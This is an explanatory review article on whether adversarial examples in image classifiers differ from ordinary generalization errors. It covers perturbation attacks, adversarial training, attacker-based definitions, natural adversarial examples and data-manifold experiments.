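# Distinguishing adversarial examples from ordinary generalization failures in neural networks

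## Background: classifiers, errors and distances between images

An adversarial example is an input that someone made or chose in order to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, which a neural network puts in the wrong category. Networks also make ordinary errors, also called natural errors or generalization failures, on inputs that nobody made or chose for that purpose. For example, a network might misclassify a picture of a dog in poor light.

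Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and ordinary generalization failures are different kinds of failure. Some distinguish them by the attacker's intent, while others argue that adversarial inputs lie apart from ordinary data. A third group considers adversarial examples ordinary errors that someone searched for, and a fourth attributes them to patterns in the data that networks learn and people overlook. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Definitions of "adversarial example" vary, but most experiments study small-perturbation examples. A small-perturbation example is a correctly classified image that has been changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same.

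### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier takes the list and returns a label.

A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and the results (the layer's activations) become the input of the next layer. The activations just before the output are the image's features. Writing $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$, the last layer computes one score for each class $c$,

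$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,$$

and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Feature space is the space in which $h(x)$ lies.

Good features make this last step easy. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a single linear layer on top of features learned without labels. Training also tends to group features by class. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) summarizes how, late in training, the features of each class's training images concentrate around the class average, while the class averages spread out until they are equally and maximally far apart. Training images that are close together in feature space therefore tend to belong to the same class, but this need not hold for other images.

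### Training data, test error and distribution shift

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a poor score. Developers then measure the network on a test set $S$ of labeled images that they kept out of training. The test error is the share of wrong answers:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y].$$

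Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, $y$ is the true label, and the bracket equals 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

A low test error reliably predicts low error on future images only if those images come from the same source as the test images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes this as the traditional setting of machine learning, in which all examples come independently from one distribution, a fixed set of probabilities over images and labels. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions.

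Even a very slight shift can lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's from 98.4% to 95.5%. Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images. They recovered nearly the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool.

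Larger shifts cause more errors. *Fast and Useful* (2026) gives results for a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, trained on 500 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The test set descriptions below follow *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).

| Test set | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Photographs from the same collection as the training data | 77.1% |
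| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs of the same classes | 66.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Non-photographic renditions (19 of the classes) | 30.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural images that are hard for ImageNet models (15 of the classes) | 4.3% |

Nobody had altered these pictures to mislead this network, and it still got most of the sketches wrong.

### Distances, errors and the region of natural images

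Calling a change to an image small requires a measure of distance. The L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across their 3,072 numbers. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference. If every number in an image changes by 8/255, about 3% of its range, the L-infinity distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is 1.74. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. Which of two changes is larger can therefore depend on the measure.

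Neither L2 nor L-infinity distance reflects the meaning of an image very well. Among handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise moved a 4 by 4.8 and left it a 4. L-infinity did better, since the noise moved the 4 by only 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart. This is one reason L-infinity became the usual choice in image research.

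Given a distance between images, we can measure how close an image is to one that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses $E$ for the error set, which contains all the inputs that a given classifier gets wrong, and $d(x, E)$ for the distance from image $x$ to the nearest of them. The error set includes inputs that no camera would produce. A low test error means that natural images rarely fall inside $E$, but nearly all of them could still lie very close to it.

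Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like television static when displayed as images. Within the space of all such lists, the images that a data source produces lie in a thin region called the data manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary along about 10 dimensions by one method and about 20 by another.

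### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a different label of their choosing. They used a standard optimization routine and kept every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labeled several different pictures "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. Goodfellow notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier the same year. The name "adversarial examples" comes from the Szegedy paper.

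The result was surprising because these networks did well on their test sets, and people had assumed that a network that generalizes to new photographs of a car would also correctly classify a nearly identical copy of a photograph it already gets right. A general weakness on blurry or noisy images did not explain the errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, left it at 51%.

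The errors also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. A network trained on one half misclassified 5.9% of the test digits altered to fool a network trained on the other. When they enlarged the alterations to an average of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Errors caused by a quirk of one training run would not transfer like this. They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable, and so almost never turn up in a test set, but lie close to practically every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

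### How small changes add up

An attacker who knows the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the image a small step in that direction. The attacker repeats this, moving the image back within the allowed distance from the original whenever a step exceeds it.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes to an image can cause a misclassification because deep networks are too linear and take very many inputs from each image. Earlier guesses were that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

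A simple classifier computes a single score $w \cdot x + b$ for an image $x$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If each input value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the score changes most when every value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions have the same sign. With $n$ input values and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score then changes by $\varepsilon m n$.

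For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072. Let each weight have size 0.01 and let $\varepsilon$ be 8/255. Each input contributes only about 0.0003, but together they move the score by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now keep the size of every change and choose its sign by coin toss. Most of the contributions cancel, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

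$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The random change typically moves the score about 55 times less than the aligned change, although the two perturbations are equally large in both L2 and L-infinity. The aligned change would alter the label of an image with a score of 0.5, while the random change would do so only if its effect on the score were nearly 29 times its typical size. The factor of 55 grows with resolution, reaching about 388 for color images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks.

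Real classifiers behave much as this arithmetic predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. A deeper network for all ten digits got 89.4% of such images wrong. When they moved an image along the attack direction, that network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. This does not fit the comparison with rational numbers, because almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction produces an error. Earlier data from Szegedy and colleagues are also consistent with the arithmetic, since their purely linear digit classifier was about as easy to fool as their networks with two hidden layers.

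The linear explanation is only approximate for deep networks, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its attacked copy lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. So a deep network does not act as one linear function over the distance of an attack. Many aligned contributions can still add up, but the worked example does not fully describe what happens inside such a network.

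### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Some defenses use detectors, which flag suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. The most thoroughly studied defense is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates perturbed images against the current network and trains it on them with their original labels. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. With training on images with random changes of the same size per pixel, the error was still 86.2%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel.

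Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Evaluators can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. An ordinary network in their study had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy was 0% with changes of up to 8/255 per input.

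Adversarial training has improved on that, but with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks under the same limit in *VanillaBench*. The most robust network reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best undefended model in the comparison.

### Average error and worst-case error

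Test error estimates an average over the data distribution $D$, which statisticians call a risk:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big].$$

Robust accuracy belongs with a different quantity. It still averages over images, but for each one it takes the worst result within distance $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big].$$

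In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replaced the count of mistakes with the loss and used the resulting expression as the objective of adversarial training. An inner search looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and an outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that the worst-case error equals the average error plus a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier gets an image right but changes its answer somewhere within $\varepsilon$. The ordinary network of Salvatore and colleagues has an average error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%. For the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, the figures are 6.4% and about 18.3%. Adversarial training has thus removed most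 of the boundary error, but the remainder is still nearly three times the average error.

Zhang and colleagues show that, in principle, a classifier can have an average error of zero and a worst-case error of 100%. In their example, the inputs are points on a line and the true label switches at every interval of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that is right everywhere has these error rates, while one that gives the same answer to every input has a rate of 50% for both. But the result depends on a convention in the formula for worst-case error, which applies the label of $x$ to every point within $\varepsilon$. Here the true label changes within that distance, so some of the perfect classifier's correct answers are counted as errors. Researchers adopt the convention because they cannot have people label every altered image. Goodfellow, who calls the whole setup a toy game for basic research,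 asks for an $\varepsilon$ small enough to preserve the class.

When the label stays the same, both risks refer to the same error set $E$. The average risk is the probability that a natural image falls inside $E$, and the worst-case risk is the probability that it falls inside $E$ or within $\varepsilon$ of it. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = 0$. At larger $\varepsilon$, a network can do well on average risk and fail completely on worst-case risk. Training against random noise did almost nothing against attacks, though it might have been expected to reduce both risks. This raises the question of whether the two risks measure different failures or the same failures from different distances.

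## The view that the attacker makes the difference

One way to separate adversarial examples from ordinary errors is by who supplied the input and why, rather than by distance. On this view, an input that an attacker sent to cause a mistake is an adversarial example, whatever it looks like, and a mistake on any other input is an ordinary error.

### Goodfellow's definition

The usual wording of this view comes from *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors. It defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to make a model err. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, later stressed three points about this definition.

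An attacker can create an adversarial example without altering an existing image. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a context that would fool the model.

A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, which people do not always give. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that defining adversarial examples by human judgment would make it impossible to fool a human. To try to fool people, they altered pictures to mislead ten networks at once and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds per picture. The alterations influenced which class people chose.

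Goodfellow's definition also includes inputs from attacks that fail. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. The adversarially trained digit network described earlier classified 82.1% of attacked images correctly, and those images still count as adversarial examples.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) adopts the definition and spells out its consequence, which is that the input need not be special in any way except that an adversary supplied it.

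### How much freedom the attacker has

A definition based on the attacker needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker can have in choosing the input and look for a realistic scenario for each.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
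| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Pirating a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

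In the boxing scenario, someone streams the match to people who have not paid for it, and an automated system looks for streams that match the copyrighted one. The pirate has to alter the video enough to escape the system while keeping the fight enjoyable. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they put up with odd cropping or a wide border, and the pirate would gain nothing by making the copy indistinguishable from the original. Real pirates already make obvious changes like these, and some film a television screen.

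Most research on defenses nevertheless assumes something close to the first level. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system where an attacker would have to obey that limit. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, a common motivating example, could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it over than alter it subtly. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it.

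### Attackers who change nothing

The small-perturbation definition starts from a correctly classified image, so it leaves out an attacker who submits an image that the network already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call the crudest version of this the test set attack, in which the attacker sends unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it because each had some test error, and many of the defenses had increased that error.

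In Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust network gets 6.4% of unaltered test images wrong, and the best undefended one gets 0.5% wrong. An attacker who submits random test images would therefore need about 16 attempts on average to find a mistake by the robust network and about 200 to find one by the undefended network, even though the robust network is much safer against small perturbations.

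The formula for worst-case error counts such images, but it averages over images drawn from the data source, while a real attacker can often choose the image. Goodfellow notes that an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input every time. A network with a test error of 0.5% would then be wrong on everything the attacker sends.

Finding such mistakes takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. Users had fooled it with ordinary pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a picture of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

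Large changes can work equally well. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defense for handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

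*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without a distance limit. The defender's model must label pictures as "bird" or "bicycle" and may abstain when unsure. An attacker wins with any picture that human judges unanimously place in one class and the model places in the other. The picture can be a perturbed image, a rotated one or an untouched photograph found by guessing and checking.

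### Definitions that leave the attacker out

Other researchers define adversarial examples by properties of the image. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, a defense that includes a detector, set two conditions. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer, $g(x)$ the prevailing human judgment, $\mathbb{S}$ the set of all possible inputs and $\mathbb{N}$ the set of inputs that occur naturally for the task, meaning with non-negligible probability. Then $x$ is an adversarial example if

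$$f(x) \neq g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad x \in \mathbb{S}\setminus\mathbb{N}.$$

The second condition excludes the test set attack. Meng and Chen acknowledge that an attacker could look for natural images that the classifier gets wrong, but they set these images aside because researchers traditionally treat such mistakes as test errors, which reflect poor generalization. They add that the search would be laborious, because people would have to collect and label large numbers of natural images.

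Meng and Chen say that the second condition limits adversarial examples to inputs that an attacker generated artificially. Yet the condition depends only on how probable the input is. If someone accidentally feeds a photograph of a tiger to a digit classifier, the classifier must output a digit, so the photograph meets both conditions even though nobody meant any harm. The apple in the mesh bag is a harder case, because whether it meets the second condition depends on how rare a picture has to be before it stops being natural.

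Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, also describe adversarial images that need no attacker. They call a misclassified image a "natural adversarial image" if an imperceptible change would make the network classify it correctly. In a small-perturbation example, the change instead causes the misclassification. They trained 40 networks, each to recognize one attribute of a face, such as whether the person is young. Nearly 73% of the training images that the networks got wrong were natural adversarial images.

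Further training corrected fewer than half of these mistakes, even though they lie so close to a right answer. Using one of their search methods, Rozsa and colleagues found 2,918 natural adversarial images in networks at an early stage of training, and 1,639 of them still qualified when training ended. An ordinary error can therefore lie as close to a correct answer as an attacker's altered image does, so closeness alone cannot reveal an attack.

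### The dispute over "natural adversarial examples"

The term "adversarial example" took on another meaning when Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labeled or tagged, and discarded any that their two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then chose clear, valid pictures from the rest by hand. The first version had 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

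Hendrycks and colleagues defend the name "natural adversarial examples" by citing Goodfellow's definition and Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker can select an existing error. They compare their photographs to those of an "adversarial photographer", a thought experiment they credit to Brown and colleagues. Under Meng and Chen's definition, most of these photographs would instead be test errors.

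Later papers use the term "natural adversarial example" in different ways. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) treats the photographs as similar to adversarial examples, except that no adversary crafted whatever misleads the network. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) applies the term to every realistic, naturally occurring image that a classifier gets wrong, which makes it a synonym for an ordinary error on such an image.

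Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate how a picture was made from how it reached the network. Someone who photographs a dragonfly and uploads the picture to iNaturalist wants to record a dragonfly, so if a network on the site misclassifies it, that is an ordinary error. When Hendrycks and colleagues pick the same picture because a network gets it wrong, it becomes an adversarial example by Goodfellow's definition, even though their purpose is research. The picture is still natural in the sense that nobody made it to fool a network, but it is adversarial because of how it was selected.

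Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A first filter left 8,925, and an automatic shortlist reduced these to 1,452. They kept only 80, though they could have chosen hundreds more. An accuracy of 2% on the final set is therefore weak evidence of how often a network would fail on dragonfly pictures in general. The selection process also weakens Meng and Chen's second reason for excluding natural errors, because the websites' users had already supplied the labels and software did most of the sorting.

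### The same pixels from two senders

Suppose a classifier receives the same image twice, identical in every pixel. The first copy comes from a shopper who photographed an apple in a mesh bag and wants the picture tagged. The second comes from an attacker who went through hundreds of photographs and chose this one because the network gets it wrong. Under the attacker-based definition, the first copy causes an ordinary error and the second is an adversarial example.

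The network gives both copies the same features and the same label. Both copies are equally far from every training image and from the data manifold. If $x_1 = x_2$, then $g(x_1) = g(x_2)$ for every function $g$, and a randomized procedure has the same probability of each result for both. So no detector that receives only the pixels can flag the attacker's copy and accept the shopper's. A real case appears in Goodfellow's lecture, where he first presents his apple photograph as natural but unusual data and a few slides later counts it as an adversarial example.

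Such coincidences are rare when the attacker alters pixels. A camera would almost never record a photograph plus a pattern of changes of exactly 8/255 up or down, so the pixels can be strong evidence of tampering. The strength of that evidence depends on what cameras and attackers usually produce and on how common attacks are. When the attacker selects an untouched photograph, the pixels provide no such evidence, and evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the sender's earlier queries.

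Being stolen is a similar property, since a stolen bicycle can be physically identical to one that its rider bought. A definition can refer to an object's history, so the thought experiment does not refute the attacker-based definition. But it does mean that the difference between the two copies lies outside the image and the network.

### What intent can explain

The main objection to this view is that a network's answer depends only on its weights and the pixels it receives, so the sender's intent cannot explain why the network errs. Hendrycks and colleagues explain their networks' mistakes without mentioning an attacker. One network labeled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. The network also took a dragonfly for a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. These explanations would be just as good if an attacker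 had sent the pictures.

Some supporters of the attacker-based definition accept this. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the errors an adversary finds by optimization are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. Ford and colleagues, including Gilmer, go further and describe errors on attacked images and on randomly corrupted ones as two forms of the same phenomenon. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) objects to the usual practice of accepting natural errors as inevitable, to be reduced by improving accuracy, while treating attacks as a separate problem. It proposes a single method for detecting both.

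The reply is that intent determines which errors occur and how often. A network has the same set of errors whether or not anyone attacks it, but an attacker can seek out inputs that a camera would almost never supply. An attacker can also adapt to the network. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from some fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them, as with any other distribution shift. If the procedure depends on the model's weights, the attacks, unlike sketches, change whenever the defender retrains, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

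Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, also distinguish unintentional anomalies, which are independent of the model, from intentional ones, which an attacker designs to make a particular model fail.

Gilmer and colleagues disagree among themselves about which properties of the error set matter to an attacker. According to the main text, a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space. In a separate passage, Goodfellow argues that for security, whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks matters more than how much volume they occupy. Moving an image by a fixed amount along the sign of the gradient yields one altered image per original. Together these images can have zero volume, but most undefended networks get them wrong.

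How often attackers appear can also decide which network a developer should use. If a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{attacked}},$$

where the two terms contain the network's accuracy on unaltered and on attacked images. Goodfellow applies this to an undefended ImageNet network and one trained to resist small perturbations, treating all errors as equally costly. The defended network does better only if attacks make up at least about 7.1% of inputs, and a stronger attack than the one tested could change that threshold. At 5% the developer should choose the undefended network and at 10% the defended one, although both networks have the same error sets in either case.

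## The view that adversarial images lie outside the data

An attacker who alters a photograph pixel by pixel usually produces an image that no camera would record. Some researchers take this to be the real difference between adversarial examples and ordinary errors. On their view, ordinary errors occur on images that the data source can produce, which lie on the data manifold, while small-perturbation adversarial examples lie off the manifold, even though they look the same as the original photographs to a person.

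On this view, training lowers the loss on images that all lie on the manifold, and a network that generalizes well also classifies most other images on the manifold correctly. But no training image determines the network's answers off the manifold, even a very short distance away. Because natural images vary along so few dimensions, almost every direction leads off the manifold.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model* illustrates the idea in three dimensions. A flat sheet represents the manifold, with red and blue training examples arranged on it in a chessboard pattern, and a network learns to separate the colors. The paper shows the network's boundary as a topographic map, which gives its height at each point of the sheet. A red example can cross this boundary by moving sideways to a blue square or by moving straight up or down, a direction in which the training examples do not vary. The vertical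 route is much shorter where the boundary runs close to the sheet.

If the view is right, adversarial images should lie measurably off the manifold, and an attacker restricted to the manifold should find few errors beyond the ordinary ones. Researchers can't test this precisely on photographs because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies, so they have turned to synthetic images generated by a known procedure.

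### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a data set of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They drew each letter in each typeface 112 times, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it at random, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the size and one for the rotation. All possible images of an A in one typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

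The *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* explains how they measured the distance to this surface. Let $\text{dec}(z)$ be the image that the program draws from the numbers $z$. Given an attacked image $\tilde{x}$, they searched for the numbers whose image comes closest to it,

$$\tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|\tilde{x} - \text{dec}(z)\|_2^2,$$

and took $\|\tilde{x} - \text{dec}(\tilde{z})\|_2$ as the distance. The search followed the gradient for 100 steps, and more steps did not improve the result.

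The attacked letters lay clearly off the manifold, and the closest point on the manifold was usually very near the original letter. The attack must therefore have pushed the letter off the manifold at nearly a right angle. If it had also moved the letter along the manifold, by rotating it for example, the closest point would have been farther from the original.

Stutz and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. Suppose the network generalizes so well that its loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold around an image $x$. A small step $v$ along the manifold then leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, which means that

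$$\nabla L(x)\cdot v = 0$$

for every such step. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves it at a right angle. The argument works only where the loss is flat along the manifold, so it is weaker near images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it may seem, however. On average, a random direction in 784 dimensions has only 6/784 of its squared length, or about 0.8%, along a six-dimensional surface. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold at about 85 degrees, yet small amounts rarely cause errors. To cause an error, a small perturbation must also point in one of the directions in which the network's output changes quickly.

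For real images of handwritten characters and small pictures of clothes, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each attacked image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbors. Attacked images again lay much farther from the approximate manifold than unaltered test images did. Stutz and colleagues note that this calculation cannot be used to detect attacks, because it requires both the original image and its attacked copy.

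### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Because the drawing program is known, an attacker can also search for errors without ever leaving the manifold. Instead of changing pixels, the attack adds a small change $\zeta$ to the numbers behind the letter and draws the letter again:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{dec}(z + \zeta).$$

An on-manifold attack produces another clean letter, perhaps rotated or sheared slightly more than the original. When Stutz and colleagues subtracted the original image from the attacked one, on-manifold attacks left a recognizable change of shape, while pixel attacks left what looked like random noise. Their study counts an on-manifold image as adversarial only if the network misclassifies it and the original label is still the most probable under the data distribution.

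Adversarial images on the data manifold exist, and an attacker finds more of them when the network generalizes poorly. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on training sets of different sizes, which gave them different test errors, and compared each network's test error with the success rates of on-manifold and pixel attacks. The success rate of on-manifold attacks rose with test error, nearly linearly for one attack. The success rate of pixel attacks stayed roughly constant whatever the test error, unless the network had been adversarially trained on pixel attacks. In simple fully connected networks, pixel attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

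Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern with two standard designs, ResNet and VGG, and with a second attack method. The pattern was less clear when they computed the attacks on one network and tried them on another. In some cases, success rates on the handwritten characters and clothes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less, which left few successful attacks to compare.

They conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". An A turned by two more degrees is still an A that the data source could have produced. If the network misclassifies it, the mistake adds to the test error whenever that A is in the test set. An on-manifold attack therefore finds ordinary errors faster than random sampling would, whereas a pixel attack finds errors that a test set drawn from the same source would almost never contain, however large it was. This explains why test error did not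 predict how often pixel attacks succeeded.

The effect of adversarial training depends on the attack used. Training on on-manifold attacks lowered the test error, much as well-chosen extra data would, but did not protect against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks did protect against them, but it made the learning problem harder because the network has to learn about noise-like directions off the manifold as well as the letters. *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Stutz, 2022) reports no inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The thesis links two practical problems of adversarial training, its need for more data than ordinary training and its severe overfitting, to the fact that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

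### Curves with almost unlimited training data

A network trained on far more data might make fewer errors of both kinds, ordinary and adversarial. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with computer-drawn curves. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a single curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program uses 1,200 random numbers to compute 100 points along the curve, draws them and works out the correct label.

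They trained a ResNet-34, another standard design, on about 66 million of these images, roughly 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set, without using any image twice. The network reached 98.75% accuracy on new curves. The task is harder than you might infer from this accuracy, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 training images and 97.95% with about 2 million.

Kindermans and Staats knew how the curves were generated, so they could also measure how difficult each one was. They changed the numbers that define a curve by increasing amounts until its true label flipped. The smallest change that flipped the label is an estimate of the curve's distance from the true class boundary. Curves near that boundary only just cross themselves or only just fail to. Kindermans and Staats chose the direction of each change using a network trained on curves from a different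 formula, which made the measurement less likely to share the errors of the network under study.

By this measure, 6% of ordinary test curves lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified. A tiny change would therefore have reversed the correct label of more than half of the misclassified curves. In many of the misclassified curves, the crossing is hard for a person to spot.

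A pixel attack with an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to notice, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and it worked on easy curves as well as difficult ones. An attack on the parameters that define the curve, which stays on the manifold, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%.

The sizes of these attacks are not comparable, because one is a distance between images and the other a distance between lists of 1,200 numbers. But small size does not seem to explain why the on-manifold attack did so little damage. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes, and accuracy was lowest, at 94.8%, with a size of 0.075. Attacks up to 64 times as large did less damage. Large changes tended to turn difficult curves into easy ones. They also often reversed the true label, and Kindermans and Staats then scored the network against the new label.

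The errors the on-manifold attack did find were milder than those from the pixel attack. They lay closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary errors, and people found them ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats call mistakes like these excusable.

### Training with pixel noise

Kindermans and Staats then asked what would happen if slightly altered images belonged to the training data. They trained another network on curves with random noise (standard deviation 0.08) added to every pixel, which they compare to inflating the manifold like a balloon. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves, as ordinary errors are. The attack patterns had covered the image with a checkerboard texture for the first network, but now concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve.

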